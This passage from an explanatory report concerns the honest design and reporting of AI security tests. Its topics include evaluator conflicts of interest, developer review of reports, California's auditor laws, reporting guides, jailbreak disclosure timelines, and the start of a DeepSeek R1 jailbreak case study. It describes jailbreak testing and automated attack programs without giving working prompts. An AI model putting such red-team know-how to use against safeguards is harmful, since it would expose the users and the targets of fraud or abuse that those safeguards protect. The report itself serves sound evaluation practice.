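This finding probably transfers to AI security tests, where a tester can also apply flawless statistics to a badly chosen comparison, but the numbers don't. Drug companies may fund trials they expect to succeed, so some of the 1.27 could reflect real differences between drugs. Medical studies are also usually reviewed by regulators, ethics committees or journal editors, whereas a vendor can publish a blog post without anyone's approval. That gives some reason to expect a larger bias in vendors' posts, but testing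 this would require vendors and independent teams to measure the same models.

### What OpenAI's evaluators agree to

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant special access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The secrecy of these contracts makes it hard to compare developers' terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is a partial exception, since it describes the company's terms as of November 2025 and reprints parts of its contracts.

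OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, as money, free use of its models or both, and says that some decline. It also says that payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, a bonus for favorable results, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI.

The terms on publication matter more. OpenAI says it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract requires assessors to submit their work "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The published excerpts list no grounds for refusal and set no deadline for a decision, but OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so other clauses may be tighter. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date. It also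 includes the terms of the contract, so an assessor who objects to them can't freely quote them.

There is a good case for giving developers some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI gave some testers of GPT-5 a version with fewer safeguards, and let others read the model's reasoning directly. A careless report could reveal dangerous instructions or trade secrets. Without any right of review, a developer would probably offer less access, and the evaluator would have less to report. Evaluators have also still published under approval requirements. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review.

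The objection is that a company with the power to approve a report can also suppress it. Readers can see the reports that OpenAI approved but not the ones it refused, delayed or softened, so they can learn little from a list of published reports about how often this happens. Even if OpenAI never refuses, evaluators may write more gently because they know it will read the draft. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text, and said that this was not true of any other report on its website. A legal team can check for trade secrets, but a communications team mainly protects the company's reputation.

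A narrower power would address most confidentiality concerns. The developer could remove specified secrets within a fixed time and publish a reply to any remaining points it disputed. The evaluator would keep control of the conclusions and could say that material had been removed. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar, in which companies have structured opportunities to correct factual errors but no undue influence on the conclusions.

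One of OpenAI's excerpts partly addresses this by lifting confidentiality from non-commercial research results obtained with the public version of a model, and from most other information after two years. But the most serious findings are likely to come from versions without safeguards, which are never released to the public. Two years is also a long wait when the leading model changes every couple of months.

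### When a contract hides the sponsor

A contract can keep an evaluation's funding secret, as happened with FrontierMath, which is a set of very hard mathematics problems rather than a security test. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on it, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at about the same time.

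In January 2025, after criticism online, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more transparent. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In a fuller statement, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was holding back. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

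OpenAI wanted a high score and had access to answers that could help it get one, but that doesn't show that it cheated. Epoch measured only about 10% when it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, but noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger harness or a different selection of problems. The 50 problems whose solutions were withheld offer a better check, since a model that had memorised the other solutions should do worse on them. With only 50 problems, though, a drop from 25% would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant.

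Naming its sponsor from the start would not have affected any of Epoch's scores. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. An evaluator who signs a contract like this one cannot tell readers who sponsored the work, which is a basic fact they need. A developer that insists on such a clause should expect people to distrust even scores that were obtained honestly.

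### Disclosure can backfire

Naming the sponsor is necessary, but experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can sometimes increase bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look suggested a figure to them. When the experimenters paid advisers for accurate estimates, the suggestions averaged about $16. When they paid advisers more for high estimates, the average rose to about $20. When they also told the estimators about this incentive, the average rose to about $24.

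The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect a discount, and because they feel free to mislead someone who has been warned.

Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure helps. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when people could pay to punish biased advisers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they knew they would have to disclose it.

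A vendor's situation is fairly close to the original experiment, because a vendor can't stop selling its products just to remove the conflict of interest from a test. An evaluator deciding whether to accept a developer's money is closer to the advisers in *Nothing to Declare*. If the results for each request are published, anyone who finds an exaggeration can expose it, which is something like the punishment in the other study. Students guessing at coins are very different from security managers choosing software, so the size of the effect may be very different too. But the experiments suggest that "the authors work for a vendor" is too little information, because readers don't know how much to discount the results.

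### What to put in a disclosure

*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) shows how much more a vendor can disclose. It tests eleven AI systems on 128 business tasks, such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases. It is a test of capability, but a security test needs the same disclosures.

| What readers need to know | What the *IB²* disclosure says |
|---|---|
| Employer and products sold | All the authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses |
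| Funding | Iterate.ai funded the study and paid the $245.99 cost of running the models |
| Free access | No tested company or service provider gave credits, discounts or early access |
| Prior review by the tested companies | None; the authors didn't notify them or offer them a reply |
| Competitors tested | Competitors sell several of the eleven systems |
| Own products left out | The test includes no Iterate.ai system |

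The most useful part of Stenstrom and colleagues' disclosure explains why leaving out Iterate.ai's own product, which many vendors would present as proof of fairness, does not resolve the conflict of interest. Iterate.ai developed the tasks while testing its own systems. The tasks may therefore suit those systems, and the eleven outside systems were the first to be tested on them without that advantage. Stenstrom and colleagues list the conflict first among the threats to their results and say that no design could remove it.

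Stenstrom and colleagues also disclose that they offered the tested companies no right of reply. This protected them from pressure, but it also removed a chance to catch mistakes. One tested system, GLM, lost marks on 24 answers because they broke the test's strict format. In 23 of these, a correctly formatted answer was surrounded by ordinary prose, and more tolerant software could have extracted most of them. Stenstrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves but leave the score unchanged, because they had published the format rule before the runs. GLM's developer might still have had something to add. A tester can get the benefit of a reply without giving up control by sending the company its results, setting a short deadline, and reporting what the company asked for and what the tester changed.

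Even this disclosure has gaps. It doesn't identify which systems compete with Iterate.ai's. It says that none of the eleven models contains an Iterate.ai component, but not whether Iterate.ai's products run on any of them. If they do, the company has a reason to want those models to do well.

Stenstrom and colleagues also withheld the name of one company that hosts a model, because the company's public terms prohibit benchmarking, so one row of the results table is not fully identified by their own standard. A tested company can evidently restrict what outsiders publish without hiring them, and testers should report such restrictions too.

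For the invented fraud test, a vendor might write:

> The testers work for a company that sells a filter against fraud requests. The company paid for the test and gains if the model looks unsafe. The test included neither the company's filter nor any competing one. The model's developer gave the testers free access and saw the results a week before publication. It asked for two corrections, and the testers made one. Of the testers' choices, counting any success in ten tries raised the success rate most, from 20% with one try to 45%.

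The last three sentences address the problem in the coin experiment. Readers learn from them which way to discount the result and what number to use instead.

### Publishing the test plan in advance

Antivirus testing has long had a similar problem, because laboratories often earn money from the companies whose products they rank. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) has a standard for such tests, and laboratories use its template to publish a plan before they start. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is one of these plans, for testing products that filter the inputs and outputs of AI models. The laboratory considered 18 products, from companies including Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. It dated the plan 4 March 2026 and scheduled testing for 18 May and publication for 20 July.

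The plan limits several choices that a tester with a conflict of interest could use to skew the results. Each product runs with its vendor's recommended default settings. Blocking and logging an attack earns full marks, blocking without logging earns 75%, and logging without blocking earns 25%. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and any change to the scoring applies to everyone. SecureIQLab has the final say. A vendor can opt out only if its product is outside the test's scope or not yet generally available, or if publication would not serve the public interest, so it can't withdraw just because it did badly.

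However, the plan's scoring rules don't give the weights for its promised weighted scores, and the plan doesn't specify how many times testers will repeat each test. The opt-out period lasts until the end of the dispute phase, when vendors have already seen their preliminary scores. SecureIQLab alone judges what serves the public interest.

In its conflict-of-interest statement, SecureIQLab says only that it has no known conflicts in its choice of vendors. Elsewhere in the plan, it says that no vendor commissioned the test, but that vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. Vendors with poor scores have little reason to buy that right, so SecureIQLab probably earns more when more products do well. The conflict-of-interest statement should include this income. Readers can still find the problem by reading the plan, which they can't do with most vendors' blog posts.

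### Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Planning an evaluation in advance constrains a tester who has a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead of paying assessors directly. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the top companies at the time. Assessors would also rotate so that none came to depend on a single company.

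The energy company Enron collapsed after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions from it in consulting fees. One case can't show how common such audit failures are, but an experiment in India provides stronger evidence. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher.

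The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories later reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show the effect of the pooled payment alone. It is still good evidence that auditors' honesty depends partly on who hires them.

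Pollution is easier to audit than an AI model because an inspector with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions, whereas an AI developer controls the versions of its model without safeguards, the records and the expert staff. Even if a fund paid METR's full costs, METR would still need the developer's cooperation. A common fund would therefore probably relieve less pressure on AI evaluators than the Gujarat scheme did on pollution auditors, unless member companies also had to give access to whichever assessor the fund selected. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have sufficient access, but their fund has no obvious way to compel developers to provide it.

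They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. The Forum represents the companies under test, so the independence of the non-profit that runs the fund would matter greatly.

### Grading how much the auditor could see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that level 1 become the baseline and that the most advanced developers aim for level 2 in the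 near term.

Presenting a brief review as a thorough audit is one of the easier ways for an evaluator to please a client, and a published level would make this harder. Readers could also see how much of a report depends on the developer's unverified claims.

But the levels mainly describe access and scope, so an auditor with full access could still soften its conclusions for a valued customer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between companies and auditors would face a waiting period. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

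Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from a large increase in auditing. The paper lists their affiliations on its first page. Their interest is a reason to question how much auditing they recommend, but there is little reason to doubt the safeguards, because most of them would make auditors' work harder.

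### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of its two new laws, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Her law still allows these contracts. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable payment for the audit does not count as one.

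The law is stricter about other ties. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues' waiting periods would prevent this.

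The auditor must give the company a report that describes the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in access. This rule is valuable because an auditor under soft pressure might leave those gaps out. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, and it doesn't require auditors to register how much of their income comes from each client. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, who must report each year on funding sources relevant to their independence.

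Few of the tests in this field would fall under AB 1405, which covers audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A vendor's blog post would not qualify, and a voluntary test of a model before release usually would not either. Neither law requires companies to have an audit.

Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from doing covered audits. An executive order moved the opening of the register forward to 2027. Mondaq gives the deadline for opening it as both 1 May and 1 December, but the later date fits better with its statement that the order moved deadlines by about a year. The responsible state agency may investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the attorney general. The law also protects auditors' employees who report violations. Their reports may be the most practical way for outsiders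 to learn that a firm has softened its findings.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing and California's rules could add to the fragmentation. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the laws. OpenAI's published terms already appear to satisfy the rule on payment, so it had little reason to oppose that rule.

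Stronger rules may follow. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California license auditors and revoke the licences of those who are not independent enough, as CalMatters reported. It also suggested that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, which would bring California close to the design that worked in Gujarat. The state would probably also need to make independent testing mandatory, as the panel recommended, because otherwise a company that disliked its assigned auditor could go without an audit.

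## Writing and publishing the results

Even a careful, honest test can mislead readers if the report omits the number of tries or the version of the model. Testers have plenty of advice on what to include. Reuel and colleagues counted 730 separate recommendations in 52 papers on AI evaluation from 2020 to 2025. But most published reports follow little of this advice, and very little of it was written for company posts about which chatbots they jailbroke.

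### Six guides and the gap between them

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide to tests in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to that draft, so the guide's details may change. The network brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July document as the network's first completed guidance.

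*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's government department for innovation and industry (ISED), is the country's contribution to a series of posts by the network's members.

The other three guides come from researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote with advice from 23 experts, is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. *EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), are short summaries of one model's results. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, are, despite the similar name, records that software assembles from results already published.

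| Guide | Scope | Sample size and uncertainty | Test selection | Conflicts of interest | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 draft, by NIST | Automated benchmark tests | A section on analysing and reporting results | A section on choosing benchmarks to fit the objective | None in NIST's outline | Benchmarks cannot meet every objective |
| Guidance from the International Network | Automated capability tests using existing benchmarks; no red-team, refusal or agent tests | Standard errors or intervals; power analysis where possible | What each benchmark measures; separate items for tuning | None | Signs that the model suspects a test; interpretation is out of scope |
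| Guidance from ISED | Any AI evaluation | Confidence intervals in almost every case | Purpose, contents, languages and age of the test set | Relationship with the developer or deployer, and interest in the result | Where the results may not apply; errors by automatic judges |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' reports | Number of items and runs; uncertainty | Threat model; an example item and response | None | Evidence that would overturn the conclusion; disagreements about it |
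| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | Results of one general-purpose model | No field in the sample cards | Benchmark, metric and prompting for each ability | No field, but names outside evaluators | Developer's footnotes; a route for challenging claims |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Published results on any benchmark | Flags missing settings and conflicting scores | Origin and structure of each benchmark | Labels results as the developer's own or an outsider's | Shows how much of the record is blank |

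None of these guides fully covers a vendor's comparison of jailbreak rates. The International Network leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards, even automated ones that only count refusals. STREAM covers chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. NIST's draft would fit a test that uses a fixed list of harmful requests and a model as the scorer, but not one in which a person changes tactics after each refusal. ISED discusses jailbreaks directly, but it offers principles rather than a form to fill in.

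NIST's next guide won't fill the gap because it is about uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, asks for comments on the draft by 22 February.

For now, a security tester's best option is probably to combine STREAM's questions about method, most of which suit any benchmark, with ISED's questions about interests and withheld material. Of the six, only ISED's includes an explicit question about conflicts of interest. Its absence from the others is surprising, given how much a tester's choices can affect a result.

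### How well published reports comply

In the largest audit, Reuel and colleagues compared public records with their own list of what a report should contain. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation. Where results from a developer and an outsider could be paired, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test and the developers 0.0%. Where several organisations had published scores on the same metric, those scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

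If two organisations publish different scores and neither gives its settings, a reader can't tell whether one of them made a mistake, so the disagreement is hard to dismiss as a documentation problem. However, nobody had promised to follow this list, and some of the missing details may exist in places the software didn't search.

Dhar and colleagues filled in their own cards for three models. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, has a safety score of 80.6 with no metric, so readers can't tell what it measures. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no metric for 6 of its 11 capability scores and no safety results. The missing safety results are less concerning because a base model hasn't yet had the training that makes a chatbot refuse requests. Three models are too few to support conclusions about the industry.

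McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could get full marks for accurately describing a weak test. That would still be an improvement, because readers could see the weakness.

### The order of a report

A good report begins with the claim, including the kind of user it concerns. ISED points out that a test may represent a typical user, an expert or a criminal, and may allow one try or hundreds of rewordings. McCaslin and colleagues also want testers to report what evidence would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. In the invented comparison of models A and B, the testers might say they would have called the two indistinguishable if the interval for the gap had included zero.

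The tester should next report the dates of the first and last requests and the exact system tested. This means giving the model's full version name rather than a label such as "Model A", the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning setting, whether any filters were on, and whether the tester used the public app or the developers' interface. The tester should also name the company that hosts the model. The International Network warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that responses can vary even at zero temperature because of how hosts process requests in batches.

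The description of the test set comes next. It includes the name of the list, how the testers selected the requests and any requests they dropped. An example request and response often helps readers more than a paragraph of description. Most people who saw the questions about dating apps in Chu and colleagues' test set would have realized that something was wrong with the category.

Testers also have to say which requests they used while adjusting their prompts, because a prompt tuned on the final test set will look better than it is. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. With 60 requests, that would leave only 12 to 18 for the final result, which is far too few, so a tester with a small set should tune on requests from another source.

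Testers should next report how many times they tried each request, what happened after a technical error, whether the attack adapted to refusals, and how much money and staff time the testing took. If they put more effort into one model than the other, they must say so before giving any scores.

The description of the judge should include the written rule for success, the judge's version and instructions if it is a model, and how often its verdicts differed from people's. A comparison of two models on 60 requests produces only 120 responses, which two people can read in a day or two, so a test of this size hardly needs an automatic judge.

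The report can then give the results, with counts before percentages and intervals beside both. It should also account for every request, including any that produced an error. The testers' interests come after the results, in the form described in the previous section.

A report should list the limitations specific to its test, starting with the one most likely to change the conclusion. A general warning such as "AI systems may behave unpredictably" doesn't help readers because it could appear in any report. A reader in Brazil would know not to rely on the result if the report said, "All 60 requests were in English, and model B's filters are newer in other languages."

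The last item is the review status, which should include the names of the people or bodies who checked the work. A preprint under review at a conference has not passed review. A developer's approval of the text does not count as peer review either, because the developer has an interest in the result.

ISED says that disclosure should be proportionate to the potential impact and risk of the system, and the International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. Even a small team, though, already knows which version it tested, how many tries it made and who pays it. Writing these facts down takes less than an hour, so a lack of money is not a good reason to leave them out.

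### An overstated summary and a sound one

Many readers will see only the summary. In the invented test, model A failed on 6 of 60 requests and model B on 15 of the same 60. A vendor that sells a filter against fraud requests might write:

> Independent tests prove that model A is 60% safer than model B. B's weaker safety training let a quarter of attacks through, putting millions of users at risk. Model A is the most secure chatbot on the market.

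A sound summary of the same data would be:

> In a small test, model B helped with more fraud requests than model A. On 2 and 3 November 2026, the testers sent 60 requests, drawn at random from a public list of 400, once to each chatbot in the version customers get. Model A helped with 6 (10%, 95% interval 5% to 20%) and model B with 15 (25%, 16% to 37%). The gap was 15 percentage points (3 to 27), so A probably refuses more of these requests, but the true gap could be small. The test did not cover other crimes or repeated tries. The testers' employer sells a filter against fraud requests. No outside expert has reviewed the work.

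The word "independent" was removed because the vendor benefits if chatbots seem to need protection. The vendor may have no tie to either developer, but most readers would take "independent" to mean that it has no stake in the results at all.

"Probably" has replaced "prove" because the paired comparison gives a p-value of 0.035, which is reasonable evidence of a difference but far from proof.

The arithmetic behind "60% safer" is correct, since 6 is 60% less than 15. However, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 11% to 82%, so giving only the single figure makes the result look more precise than it is. "Safer" is also too broad, because model A could be better at refusing fraud requests and worse at resisting hijacking.

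The revised text replaces "a quarter of attacks" with 15 requests from a named list, each tried once. The figure could be much higher for both models if each request were tried ten times.

The phrase about weaker safety training is a causal claim that the test can't support. The two products may differ in their training, filters, system prompts and settings, and any of these could explain the gap. To find out whether B's filter caused it, the testers would have to run B with and without the filter on the same requests, at the same time and with everything else unchanged. Similarly, a developer that changed its model or test set when it added new safeguards can say only that attack success fell after the changes, not that the safeguards caused the fall.

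The claim about millions of users is misleading because, if B helps a fraudster, the people at risk are mostly the fraudster's targets, who may never have used B. The test also didn't measure harm, and some of the help might be no better than what a search engine would provide.

"The most secure chatbot on the market" is a ranking of every chatbot, based on a test of two.

The sound summary is three times as long, but it still begins with the finding. A tester can be cautious and still report a result prominently and acknowledge that 6 and 15 are different.

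### Charts and rankings

A chart can overstate a result even when every number in it is right. If a bar chart of the two failure rates starts its axis at 5% instead of zero, B's bar will be four times as tall as A's, although B's rate is only two and a half times as high. Bars should start at zero, show the interval and have the count printed beside them.

The choice between charting failures and charting refusals also matters. A chart of refusal rates would show 90% for A and 75% for B, and the bars would look fairly similar. Both versions are accurate, but a vendor will tend to prefer the failures and B's developer the refusals, so a report that shows one should state the other in the caption. For a comparison of two models, the clearest chart is often a single point for the difference between them, with its interval and a line at zero, because readers tend to misread overlapping error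 bars.

Rankings discard even more information. Suppose five chatbots fail on 6, 8, 9, 11 and 15 of 60 requests. A test of all five rates together gives a p-value of about 0.2, so equally safe chatbots could easily have produced these scores, yet a table numbered from one to five would present their order as a finding. Evaluators could instead list the chatbots alphabetically and say that the sample was too small to rank them. A larger sample might separate the best from the worst without separating the three in the middle from each other, in which case the table should show three groups.

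A chart also shouldn't mix scores from different tests. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that compared their own models with outdated scores from competitors. A score copied from a competitor's system card comes from a different judge and harness, and often a different number of tries, but readers can't see these differences in the chart.

### Telling the developer before publication

Whether a tester needs to warn the developer depends on what the report reveals. The counts 6 and 15 don't help an attacker, so it is enough to give the developers a few days to check the facts. A new jailbreak that works on a public model is more like a flaw in ordinary software, and testers should report it privately to the developer before publishing.

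Conventional security has familiar deadlines for disclosing flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI has no equally settled rule, as Nicholas Carlini complained at the Stanford workshop. Ninety days is a sensible starting point for a new technique, but the leading model typically stays in the lead for just over half that time. A tester who holds everything back for 90 days may publish a result about a model that few people still use.

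The tester can publish the success rates and a general warning soon, and hold back the working technique until the deadline. The tester should give both dates in the first message to the developer and keep to them if the developer doesn't reply. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, the tester should warn all of the companies on the same day.

Waiting to publish helps less when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't change the copies people already have. But the delay still gives companies that build products on the model time to add a filter.

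Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI. They found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The policies generally covered flaws such as unauthorised access to data, but often excluded jailbreaks. A tester who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to tell, or may get an automatic reply that the problem is out of scope. It is worth keeping a record of the attempt to report it and telling a government institute as well.

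Testers may also put themselves at risk, because attacking a model's safeguards usually breaks its terms of use, and the company could suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that companies should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to act against outsiders who test AI systems in good faith and follow published rules. They also propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

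Companies can reasonably worry that criminals would call themselves researchers to claim a safe harbour, so the protection can be conditional on reporting the flaw privately, leaving other people's data alone and stopping once the flaw is clear. Few criminals would meet those conditions. Without a safe harbour, cautious testers will avoid the companies most likely to object, and those companies' products will look safer than they are because fewer people have tested them.

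Dhar and colleagues also propose giving readers a way to challenge published claims. Each report would link to a form and name the team responsible for responding, and developers would publish their criteria and timelines for a decision. The same process would work equally well for vendors' reports. A developer that thinks a vendor tested the wrong version should have a way to dispute the report other than posting on social media.

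### Withholding dangerous details

Testers sometimes have good reasons to keep part of a test private. ISED divides the audience into the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. The public gets enough to understand and assess the result. Trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

For a test that involves weapons or cyberattacks, ISED suggests publishing a description of the test set's contents, an explanation of how the testers built and validated it, and perhaps some synthetic examples. For jailbreaks, it suggests withholding anything that could help an attacker reproduce the method. In the invented fraud test, the testers might therefore publish the 60 topics and one mild request in full, but not the wording that made model B comply.

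Readers then have to trust the tester about the part they can't see. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The statement is most useful if the third party describes in it what it did. Readers can use "We read all 60 requests, re-scored the 120 responses and got 6 and 16", but "We reviewed the methodology" could mean that someone skimmed a document.

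A tester can make this check harder to cheat by publishing a hash of the withheld file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and any change to the file changes the string. If the third party later gets the file and calculates the same hash, the tester can't have replaced awkward requests since publication.

Finding the third party is the weak point in this arrangement. Government institutes have limited time and are more likely to spend it on a leading developer's weapons tests than on a small vendor's fraud test. A university researcher under a confidentiality agreement could fill the role for most tests, provided the report states whether the vendor paid for the work.

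Secrecy can also hide embarrassing mistakes, so the report should give a reason for each thing it leaves out. It might leave out the requests because they could help attackers, but that is a poor reason to withhold the number of tries or the judge's error rate.

ISED recommends holding back part of every benchmark to keep it out of later models' training data. The private part also serves as a control. If next year's model refuses 95% of the published requests but only 70% of similar private ones, it has probably learned the published ones. According to ISED, a large share must stay private for this to work, because a developer can use even a modest number of published requests to generate many similar ones for training.

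### Item-level data, versions and corrections

For models A and B, the results for each request would fit in a spreadsheet with 120 rows. Each row could list the request's code number and topic, the model version, the time, the judge's verdict and the human label. With this file, anyone could repeat the paired test, try a stricter rule for borderline responses or check whether one topic produced most of the failures.

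The International Network also tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the judge's inputs and answers, and to mark which runs were for debugging and which produced the final result. Evaluators can keep these logs private, but they will need them when somebody questions a score, and a third party can't verify much without them.

The network also recommends numbering versions of an evaluation the way programmers number software. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is fixed. Readers would then know not to compare scores from versions 1.2.0 and 2.0.0.

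A correction to a published report should appear at the top with its date, the old and new figures, the reason for the change and whether the conclusion still holds. The old version should stay available. OpenAI should have explained why it changed its EVMbench figures. *Evaluation Cards*, a paper by specialists in reporting, gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews in its abstract but 101,955 and 12 in its introduction. The differences are too small to affect the findings, but a reader who wants to cite one of the numbers has to guess which is right.

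If a developer fixes a weakness after publication, the tester should add a dated note and leave the original result in place, because it is still true of the version tested. A retest should have its own entry and include new requests alongside the old ones, since the developer may have fixed only the examples it received.

### What to tell the press

Journalists often work from the press release, so its first few lines should include the main qualifications. For the invented test, one sentence can include most of them: "In a small, unreviewed test by a company that sells fraud filters, model B helped with 15 of 60 fraud requests and model A with 6." The release should link to the full report, which must already be public. If a company publishes its figures weeks before its methods, journalists may report results that nobody can check yet.

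The headline shouldn't claim more than the summary does. "Security firm finds model B gave more help with fraud than a rival in small test" is accurate, even if it is dull. If the company thinks nobody will cover the story under that headline, the result may not be worth a press release.

A journalist should attribute the result to the company and say what it sells in the same sentence. FedScoop does part of this in its report on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI made in partnership with NIST's centre. It attributes the scores to Scale and also gives the number of questions, which lets readers estimate the margin of error. For a single percentage, the margin is at most about one divided by the square root of the number of independent questions, or about 4 percentage points for 600 questions and 13 for 60.

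When a study has not been peer reviewed, the journalist needs to say so, but many readers won't know what to make of that. It helps to explain what is missing, for example that no outside expert has checked how the testing company chose the requests or scored the answers. The journalist can partly make up for the missing review by sending the full report to a specialist with no ties to the testing company or the developers, and by asking the developers whether the test used the version available to the public. If the testing company won't say how many times it tried each request, the journalist should report that refusal next to the success rate, or leave the rate out of the story.

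## Reading published tests of one model: DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems in writing before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's best models, reportedly at a small fraction of the training cost, and anyone could download it. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a blog post reporting a 100% attack success rate against R1, and many news sites repeated the figure. The post has enough detail to check some of its claims but not others.

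### The 50 requests

The team drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each one. It also tested five other models. It set the temperature to zero. Software detected refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco says the total cost was less than $50.

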